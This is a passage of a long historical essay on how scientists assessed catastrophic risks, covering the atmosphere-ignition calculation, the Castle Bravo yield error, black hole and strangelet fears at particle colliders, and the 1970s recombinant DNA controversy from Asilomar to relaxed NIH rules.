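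People now use the story in arguments about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but tested a bomb anyway. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. The LessWrong walk-through replies that the physicists had settled the question before the test, and that they were worried about nitrogen, not oxygen. The correction is fair for Bethe and his colleagues, but Compton may have believed something close to Zhao's version.

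### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15. The journalists Joseph and Stewart Alsop reported similar figures that April, writing that the designers had expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, a reprinted article from the period.

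The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, and the designers misjudged one of the lithium's two forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lithium splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers were counting on this reaction. But more than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which they treated as nearly inert.

It is nearly inert when the neutrons are slow. The neutrons in a fusion explosion are fast, and a fast neutron can break lithium-7 apart:

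*lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron*

This reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, so on its own it would make the explosion slightly weaker. But the tritium it produces fuses with deuterium and releases 17.6 MeV, so most of the material the designers had assumed was inert acted as fuel. The reaction also replaces the neutron it absorbs with another, which can cause more reactions, including fission in the bomb's uranium.

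The explosion threw up a cloud of radioactive coral dust, which drifted east over inhabited islands. On Rongelap Atoll it fell as a white powder. American forces did not evacuate the people there until about two days later. Many already had symptoms of radiation sickness by then, and some developed thyroid tumours years afterwards. The dust also fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the area the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The article reprinted by the Future of Life Institute put the number of people poisoned at several hundred. The wind partly determined where the dust fell, but a bomb of the expected size would have made much less of it.

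### One right and one wrong

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two episodes in *The Precipice* (2020). He notes that American weapons scientists made two major calculations about fusion and got one right and one wrong. He argues that this record shows they were too unreliable for anyone to stake humanity's future on their calculations, though he does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

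Two cases are a small sample, and people remember these two because the stakes were so high. Bethe described a third in his interview. In 1942 the Berkeley group also thought a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and later found that it was very difficult. This helps Ord's case, because the same people got another calculation wrong in the same summer. But they had overestimated how easily fusion would start, and if they made the same kind of error about the air, it was less likely to ignite than they thought.

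Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, but this ratio can't be compared with the lowest safety factor in LA-602, which was 1.6. Bravo's ratio compares the energy the bomb released with the energy its designers predicted. The safety factor is the rate at which hot air loses energy divided by the rate at which it gains energy, and 1.6 is its lowest value at any temperature. A bomb with 2.5 times the expected yield can heat more air, or heat it further, but the air will still lose energy faster than it gains it.

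A bigger bomb does weaken one of the other protections, the difficulty of heating enough air. A ball of air 57 metres in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating them to 10 MeV would take more than 20,000 megatons, even if all the bomb's energy went into that ball and none into the electrons. Bravo's predicted yield of 6 megatons was too small by a factor of more than 3,000, and its actual yield of 15 megatons was too small by a factor of more than 1,000.

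This protection is weaker for another reaction that LA-602 covers, in which the two nitrogen nuclei become oxygen and carbon. These heavier products stop sooner in air, so the ball needs a radius of only 7 metres, and the same arithmetic gives an energy of about 40 megatons. The Soviet bomb of 1961 exceeded that, although much of a real bomb's energy goes into its own materials and into radiation. But this reaction releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, so energy losses exceed gains by a wider margin, and that margin is the main reason the reaction would not ignite the air.

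The two groups also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted to predict the yield, so they used their best estimates, which could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger. If they had overlooked one of the ways two nitrogen nuclei can react, as Bravo's designers overlooked what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, it would hardly have mattered, because they had already assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision led to fusion and released 17.7 MeV. To be wrong about ignition, they would have had to underestimate the reaction rate even after this exaggeration, overestimate the radiation loss by more than half, or miss an entirely different way for the air to burn.

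Ord's comparison is still a good argument against relying on the reputation of the people who did the calculation. Bravo's designers were experts working on their own bomb, and they failed to account for what most of the lithium in it would do. Their mistake did terrible harm to the people of Rongelap and the crew of the Lucky Dragon, but the harm was limited, and afterwards weapons designers knew about lithium-7. A mistake about igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to correct it. LA-602 could allow for uncertain numbers by exaggerating them, but not for a way of burning that nobody had thought of. The chance that a safety argument is itself flawed became a central issue in the later dispute over particle colliders.

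## Black holes and strangelets at particle colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and crashes them into each other. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, started up in 2000 and collides the nuclei of gold atoms. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly collides protons, runs through a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, first sent beams around it in September 2008. Before each machine started, people outside the field warned that it might destroy the Earth.

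Johnson's law review article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the dispute to Walter Wagner, who had studied some physics and worked in nuclear medicine. In a 1999 letter to Scientific American, Wagner asked whether RHIC might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, a lump of matter called a strangelet, which became the other main fear even though he thought it implausible too. After the press took up the story, Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

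In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy to stop the LHC. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and by the end of 2009 no court had ruled on the physics. CERN has legal immunity in both its host countries. Johnson points out that a judge who did hear such a case would struggle to find a neutral expert, because anyone qualified to testify either has a career in physics to protect or fears that the collider could create a dangerous black hole.

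### The feared mechanisms

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole, because gravity between two particles is far too weak. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger over very short distances. A proton collision might then produce a microscopic black hole. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, so one this small should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody has observed this radiation. If Hawking was wrong, the black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly absorb the planet.

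A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Some physicists have speculated that such matter is more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, convert them and grow, until the whole planet was strange matter. According to *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the Brookhaven reviewers Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, this could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and their charge were negative. The reviewers considered each of these four conditions unlikely.

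The third fear was that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, and that a violent enough collision could push a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Cosmic rays and the problem of speed

The builders' main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can produce. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated for CERN that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times. The Sun is a much bigger target and has received the equivalent of about a billion such programmes.

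This reply works very well against the third fear, because a change in empty space would have spread to us from wherever it began. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth by now. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so its chance of being the first to set off the change is at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

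The cosmic-ray argument works less well for black holes and strangelets. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light and would cross the Earth in a twentieth of a second and continue into space. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a few of the products might move slower than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and would stay. The Earth's long survival under cosmic rays therefore does not show that it would survive a slow black hole.

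For strangelets, physicists looked for places where any made by cosmic rays would slow down. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has undergone about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it could do any harm. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rujula and Heinz considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be slow. New stars would sweep up these strangelets and then explode, and astronomers see too few stellar explosions for this to happen often. But a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous at RHIC and still decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in both arguments and said that their case rested on theory.

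### White dwarfs and neutron stars

The best answer to the warnings about black holes came in June 2008, three months before the LHC's first beam. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued in stages, each assuming that the previous argument fails.

They began with the reasons to expect a microscopic black hole to decay. One is Hawking's result that black holes lose mass by emitting radiation. A more general reason is that in quantum physics anything that can decay will, unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law forbids the decay of a black hole made from quarks.

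Suppose a black hole made in a collider did not decay. Most such black holes would be electrically charged, because the quarks that form them are, and matter slows charged particles down. The Earth would stop those produced by cosmic rays, up to a mass of about 7 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and the LHC was designed for collisions of 14 TeV). The Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so these charged black holes must be harmless or not exist.

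It would be odd for black holes to lose their charge without also emitting Hawking radiation, because both processes rely on much the same quantum physics. But if they did, the neutral black holes could pass straight through the Earth and even the Sun, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth.

How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to harm the Earth. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy a white dwarf within several million years. These ranges overlap, so every possible reach is either harmless to the Earth or ruled out by the survival of white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano named eight suitable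 stars, between about 100 million and 2.5 billion years old. They chose stars with weak magnetic fields because cosmic rays would lose energy in a strong field before reaching the surface.

Giddings and Mangano checked the result with neutron stars, which are denser still but strongly magnetic. Some neutron stars orbit a companion star, and cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes that fly on into the neutron star, unaffected by its magnetism. This check is weaker because it depends more on what cosmic rays are made of. In all their calculations, they assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, much as LA-602 had exaggerated every uncertain danger.

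Four of the five people who wrote CERN's safety review worked at CERN, including Mangano, so it was not an outside audit. But physicists elsewhere could check the calculation because it was public.

### How much risk is acceptable

Kent, who also questioned Compton's three-in-a-million figure, objected to how the earlier reports had described their risk estimates. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had concluded that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. No government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review was worse, since it said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". A later version omitted the phrase after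 Kent criticised it, but he found that Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the old version in April 2003.

These numbers are upper limits, not estimates. The survival of the Moon and the stars shows only that the risk is no higher than a certain level, and as Kent says, the real risk may be zero. But he is right that a limit is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high. For comparison, he used the British rules on radioactive waste, which treat a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people as roughly the highest acceptable risk. Scaled up to the world's population, that limit becomes about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. De Rujula told New Scientist that multiplying the risk by the population was "absurd", although it is an ordinary step in risk analysis.

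Kent's criticism discredits the public reassurances more than the physics. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had listed ways the limits might fail but added that none of them affected the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's standard of 1 in 10¹⁵ is so strict that no single calculation could meet it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound, but people need the probability with the possibility of a mistake included. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the safety argument is sound", then:

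*P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)*

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

*P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001*

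The formula gives about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so a lower reported risk would hardly change the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, and using that figure in the formula still gives about one in a million.

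One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw in a safety argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the strangelet argument of Dar, De Rujula and Heinz. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival shows the risk is low. The argument ignored that nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

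Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments this good were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low, and concluded that CERN's review should not settle the question.

The 0.15% is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, found that Giddings and Mangano had used a simplification that would miss up to half of the black holes the Earth traps at the higher energies of a proposed future collider. This did not change the conclusion about the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that some would be trapped. Even if their white dwarf calculation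 were completely wrong, the Earth would be in danger only if extra dimensions existed, were the right size, and produced black holes that neither evaporated nor kept their charge. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of all this, but it is probably far below 0.15%.

### Several arguments at once

The physicists addressed the risk of a flawed argument by relying on more than one. Jaffe and colleagues say that a catastrophe at RHIC would require several independent theoretical arguments to all be wrong. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept this reasoning and praise Giddings and Mangano for using it.

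Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work if one mistake can undermine all three arguments. If the chance of such a shared mistake is even 1 in 100,000, it is 10,000 times more likely than three separate mistakes. Kent warned about this for strangelets, because the limits drawn from the Moon and the stars also depend on theory.

For black holes, an error in one safety argument would usually strengthen another. If Hawking's physics is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they will probably keep their charge as well, so the Earth and the Sun would stop them. If black holes grow faster in the Earth than Giddings and Mangano thought, they should also grow faster in white dwarfs, which makes the survival of those stars even stronger evidence that colliders are safe. The remaining doubt is therefore much smaller than the one in a million in the worked example.

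CERN had good reason to dismiss the warnings by the time the LHC started. Dismissing them would have been harder to defend in the 1990s, when CERN decided to build the machine, because nobody had yet worked out the white dwarf argument.

Brookhaven's dismissal was also sound, though its reasoning had more flaws. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes. But Jaffe and colleagues had a second reason: earlier colliders had smashed individual quarks and other elementary particles together at higher energies than RHIC would. On strangelets, they had the four unlikely conditions and theoretical grounds for thinking that older, less powerful machines were more likely to make them. The case for safety did not depend on the unsound claim about a comfortable margin.

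Neither laboratory weakened its collisions because of the warnings, so precautions do not explain the absence of a disaster. A few uneventful years at the LHC could not have ruled out a trapped black hole, because even in the fastest cases that Sokolov and Pshirkov considered, one would take at least about 100,000 years to consume the Earth.

The same reasoning does not automatically show that the next collider would be safe. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They could rule out charged stable black holes completely, but neutral ones only in part. They wrote that better data on cosmic rays or more astronomical observations could rule out the rest.

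## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

The biologists who developed the recombinant DNA technique raised the alarm about it themselves, unlike the physicists who answered outsiders' warnings about particle colliders. Most outsiders joined in only in 1976, when some of the biologists were already becoming less afraid.

The technique depends on enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, leaves a few unpaired bases at each cut, and these "sticky ends" pair with the ends of any other DNA that EcoRI has cut, whatever organism it came from. A second enzyme seals the join. *Construction of Biologically Functional Bacterial Plasmids In Vitro* (Cohen, Chang and colleagues, 1973) describes joining pieces of two plasmids this way and putting the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The new plasmid worked and had genetic properties of both originals. Bacteria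 copy their plasmids as they multiply, so a biologist who gets one gene into one bacterium soon has billions of copies. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen describes how his group did the same with genes from a toad.

Most of these experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s. The technique frightened people because the strain's wild relatives live in the human gut.

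### The alarm from inside

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 comes from monkeys and causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might settle in somebody's gut and spread a cancer gene, and he telephoned Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger. He then consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. Mertz had not seriously considered this risk before, but she already had doubts about genetic engineering in general, and she told Berg she would not go on.

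Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to Nature and Science asking whether there were good experiments that nobody should do. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) says that the two never sent it, because they feared retaliation from the laboratory's director, James Watson. Watson had helped discover the structure of DNA and was one of the most powerful people in the field. Published statements may therefore understate how worried some builders were.

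There was already some evidence about SV40 in people, because manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some of it contained the virus. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that about 100 scientists reviewed the data in January 1973. Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine, with no sign of a change in their cancer rates, though everyone could see that a fuller search was needed. The data were reassuring about the virus but did not address Pollack's worry that a bacterium might go on copying the viral genes inside the gut.

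By 1974 other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg was shocked that some of them wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up. In July he and ten colleagues, including Watson, published the letter asking scientists to hold off on two types of experiment. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risk they were worried about. Many scientists were dismayed, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

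### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the work. On the second day Watson called for ending the moratorium without imposing the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, then asked whether anybody in the audience believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

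Brenner also promoted the meeting's most useful idea, "biological containment". In addition to sealed rooms and careful technique, biologists could use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants voted to resume most experiments under safeguards. Only four or five voted against, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the final wording.

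Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, thought the meeting had the wrong experts. He asked one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The people who knew most about splicing genes often knew little about infection, and many biochemists treated bacteria as just another chemical reagent. This helps explain why the builders could be more frightened than the disease specialists.

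The NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air flowed in. The biological scale began with ordinary K-12, called EK1. EK2 required a K-12 weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm this.

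Weakening the bacteria could not rule out escape. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, and in the 1970s biologists still sometimes sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth. If someone swallowed a millilitre of an EK2 strain, about ten bacteria might survive. The case for safety therefore also depended on what the surviving bacteria would do.

### The dispute in Cambridge

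*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the guidelines applied only to federally funded research and that the committee that wrote them consisted mostly of scientists who used the technique or planned to. Asilomar was meant to calm the public, but *Time* reports that newspapers responded with scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later.

The best-known confrontation took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long feuded with the university and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He warned that scientists might make something "that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. The city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. After the second, it voted 5–4 for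 a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, later extended by another three.

At the first hearing, Singer and the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne defended the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. The critics were Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, who were married to each other. So most of the prominent "outsiders" were also professional scientists, though they did not splice genes themselves.

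The critics raised different objections. Wald, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, warned that the technique might breed new diseases, new sources of cancer and new epidemics. Hubbard doubted both its safety and its promised benefits. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work had helped others find the structure of DNA, objected that nobody can take back a new form of life after releasing it, and thought it foolish to use a bacterium that lives in people. Robert Sinsheimer, who ran the biology division at the California Institute of Technology and had been at Asilomar, worried mainly about evolution. He believed that a natural barrier stopped bacteria and higher organisms from exchanging genes, and that nobody could predict what would happen if biologists broke it.

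A Harvard critic made a similar point in a debate with a colleague, Matthew Meselson, published as *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (The Harvard Crimson, 1976). Meselson had said that the technique only sped up a natural process. The critic replied that a change to one amino acid takes about six million years to become normal in a species, while biologists could now move whole blocks of genes overnight. The critic also gave practical reasons to distrust containment. The guidelines required insect control, but the building where both worked was full of ants that nobody could get rid of. Staff at the army's Fort Detrick laboratories had suffered 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years, despite the strictest precautions. The critic proposed moving the work to a few national or regional laboratories away from cities, rather than banning it.

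The Fort Detrick numbers were good evidence that organisms infect the people who handle them, but weaker evidence about K-12, because the army's staff worked with organisms that already caused disease.

Some critics made specific objections. A submission in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued against using bacteria to make human insulin because *E. coli* might then produce insulin in people's guts. It proposed collecting more pig insulin from slaughterhouses instead, because pig insulin differs from human insulin by only one amino acid and suits most patients.

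Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, went furthest. In the organisation's *Current Opinion* (1976), its Boston group called for a halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The halt would cover universities, industry and biological warfare research, and would last until the public had a say, researchers had reassessed the risks, and safer methods were available.

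### The builders' answers

In a letter to the council on 2 July 1976, Berg (1976) argued that the risks were "largely conjectural" and that the guidelines were already stricter than any scientific evidence required. He added that P3 laboratories had a record that people could check, and that most experiments would also need bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. He thought it close to dishonest to call the benefits hypothetical and the risks real. He asked what "self-appointed vigilante groups" would condemn next, and suggested that the city help monitor the laboratories instead of suppressing the work.

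In the letter, Berg admitted that there were potential risks and made a reasonable case for how the rules would control them. But he was poorly placed to complain that his critics were relying on conjecture, because he had asked for a worldwide halt on the same basis two years earlier.

Watson was more scornful. By 1977 he was saying publicly that he had been wrong to sign the 1974 letter, that there was no evidence of any danger, and that the whole affair was a waste of time and money. Yet in 1973, when a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer, Watson had disagreed because the people who died might have no connection with the research.

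The council asked a board of nine residents to investigate, including a nurse, an engineer and a social worker. None did research of this kind. They heard 75 hours of testimony. One of them, Sheldon Krimsky, wrote in a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article that scientists who called the work free of risk often argued from analogy or drew broad conclusions from little data. In January 1977 the board nevertheless decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. It wanted laboratories to monitor for escaped organisms, and it asked the federal government to keep a register of workers in case harm took years to appear. According to The Economist's *One city’s concern*, the board concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages. The council made most of the board's recommendations law in February.

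This was probably the best answer available at the time. The board neither accepted the reassurances on trust nor treated gaps in them as proof of danger.

Congress was considering national rules that, unlike the guidelines, would also cover private companies. Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to regulate the research. Berg and many other biologists lobbied against the bills, and none became law. By October 1977 Berg had decided that the evidence no longer supported his original fear.

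### Whether K-12 could cause an epidemic

Wald's epidemic could have happened only if several things went wrong. The bacteria had to leave the laboratory, most likely in a worker's gut. They had to survive there or pass their plasmid to other bacteria that could. The foreign gene had to do something harmful, and the bacteria had to spread from person to person.

The best evidence on whether K-12 could survive in the human gut came from experiments in which Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, fed it to volunteers. They presented the results at Asilomar. The bacteria disappeared within days and seemed unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Decades in the laboratory had left K-12 badly adapted to life in the gut.

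In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review this evidence for the NIH. They also considered experiments in which researchers had tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes that help other strains of *E. coli* cause disease. None had produced a fully dangerous strain. These failed attempts are more convincing evidence than a few years without accidents. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. But the agreement covered only epidemics caused by K-12. Some participants wrote afterwards that the meeting had not ruled out K-12 passing a plasmid to a hardier wild strain.

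The next question was whether a foreign gene would do anything harmful inside K-12. In 1977 biologists discovered, partly by using recombinant DNA, that many animal genes contain long interruptions. Animal cells edit these out before they make a protein, but bacteria can't, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* will rarely produce a working protein. Nobody at Asilomar knew this when the participants put experiments with random animal DNA in the highest hazard class. The discovery made those experiments much less worrying.

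It did not weaken the insulin warning, because companies designed their insulin genes to work in bacteria. But to cause harm, those bacteria would still have had to colonise someone's gut, and digestion destroys insulin, which is why diabetics have to inject it.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. Their group used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount leaves detectable antibodies. Working in a P4 laboratory, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria did not infect the mice with polyoma. Purified recombinant DNA containing two copies of the viral DNA end to end did infect mice when injected, but it was far less infectious than the virus itself.

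Most molecular biologists took the experiment to show that putting a virus's DNA into K-12 was safer than handling the virus. Critics pointed to the positive results and said that recombinant DNA had given the virus a new way to infect an animal. Both descriptions are accurate, but the epidemic the critics feared required living bacteria to carry the infection, and those bacteria had failed to infect animals even when injected. The experiment tested only one virus in one weak strain, however.

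Sinsheimer's concern about breaching natural barriers was a separate issue. Chang and Cohen (1977), in *In vivo site-specific genetic recombination promoted by the EcoRI restriction endonuclease*, built plasmids in which foreign DNA interrupted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Inside living bacteria, EcoRI cut the DNA and the loose ends rejoined, as they did in biologists' test tubes. Opponents of the bills in Congress emphasized this result. It showed that such recombination can happen in a living cell, but because the plasmids were designed for the experiment, it could not show how often this happens in nature or between distant species. Berg and Singer say that later research found such exchanges in nature, and that the concern about natural barriers has largely disappeared.

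### Relaxing the rules

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and then revised them every few months. By the early 1980s it had removed almost all controls on ordinary experiments. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by growing recombinant *E. coli* in industrial tanks.

Some of the most cautious builders changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, had responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum that called for even tighter restrictions in some respects. He then spent a long time creating a weakened strain of K-12 for the guidelines. The NIH's archive records that Curtiss came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and asked for easier rules. His change of mind is better evidence than Watson's impatience because he had started out cautious and knew the organism very well.

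Relaxing the rules was a good test of the epidemic warning, because people would soon have noticed an epidemic. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that biologists had done millions of experiments, most without regulation and some in high schools, and that nobody had documented any harm to public health. Slower harms such as cancer are harder to detect, but nobody has found any in more than forty years of wide use of recombinant DNA.

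Precautions explain part of the outcome. By 1979 Berg thought that his group would have raised the issue differently if they had known that nearly everyone would use K-12, with plasmids that cannot spread by themselves. They had imagined biologists using all sorts of *E. coli*, including strains that thrive in people. K-12 was already the usual laboratory strain, but the guidelines made it nearly compulsory, and nobody knows what biologists would have used without them. The warning about epidemics from K-12 was a false alarm, but the evidence does not show that the same experiments would have been harmless in every bacterium.

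The timing of a dismissal also matters. In February 1975 the feeding experiments supported Watson, but specialists had not reviewed them together and nobody had tested tumour virus DNA in an animal, so his call to drop the detailed restrictions was partly lucky. By late 1977 Berg had sound reasons to dismiss the risk of an epidemic from K-12, and the polyoma results later strengthened them. This firmer evidence was worth the modest delay. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strict rules that followed lasted just under four years before the NIH substantially relaxed them.

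### What the debate left out

Susan Wright, a historian of science who had started the public dispute at the University of Michigan in 1976, thinks this account is too flattering to the builders. Her book *Molecular Politics* describes how companies, scientists and other interest groups competed to control the technology. In her view, new evidence only partly explains why the rules were relaxed, since a lot of scientific uncertainty remained. The public was asking about the dangers of genetic engineering, but scientists had narrowed the question. At the meetings that produced the reassuring consensus, they discussed whether one weakened strain could cause an epidemic by accident. That was the easiest question to answer, and people then treated the answer as though it covered the other dangers too.

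Plenty of money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the NIH rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Wright's objection does not support the epidemic claim. The results of the feeding experiments and the polyoma experiments in mice would mean the same whoever paid for them, and there has been no epidemic since the rules were relaxed, whatever any committee chose to discuss. But she is right that the evidence covers much less than the original debate did. Asilomar left out weapons, and Berg and Singer say that its organisers also deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications seemed remote.

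George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the beginning, told The Harvard Crimson that people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse and worried almost entirely about accidents. That was true of most of the builders, but Science for the People had called for a halt to biological warfare research in 1976. The Soviet Union was already running a secret programme to engineer biological weapons. Scientists who left the programme later described strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Adding new drug resistance to bacteria was one of two things Berg's letter had asked everyone not to do.

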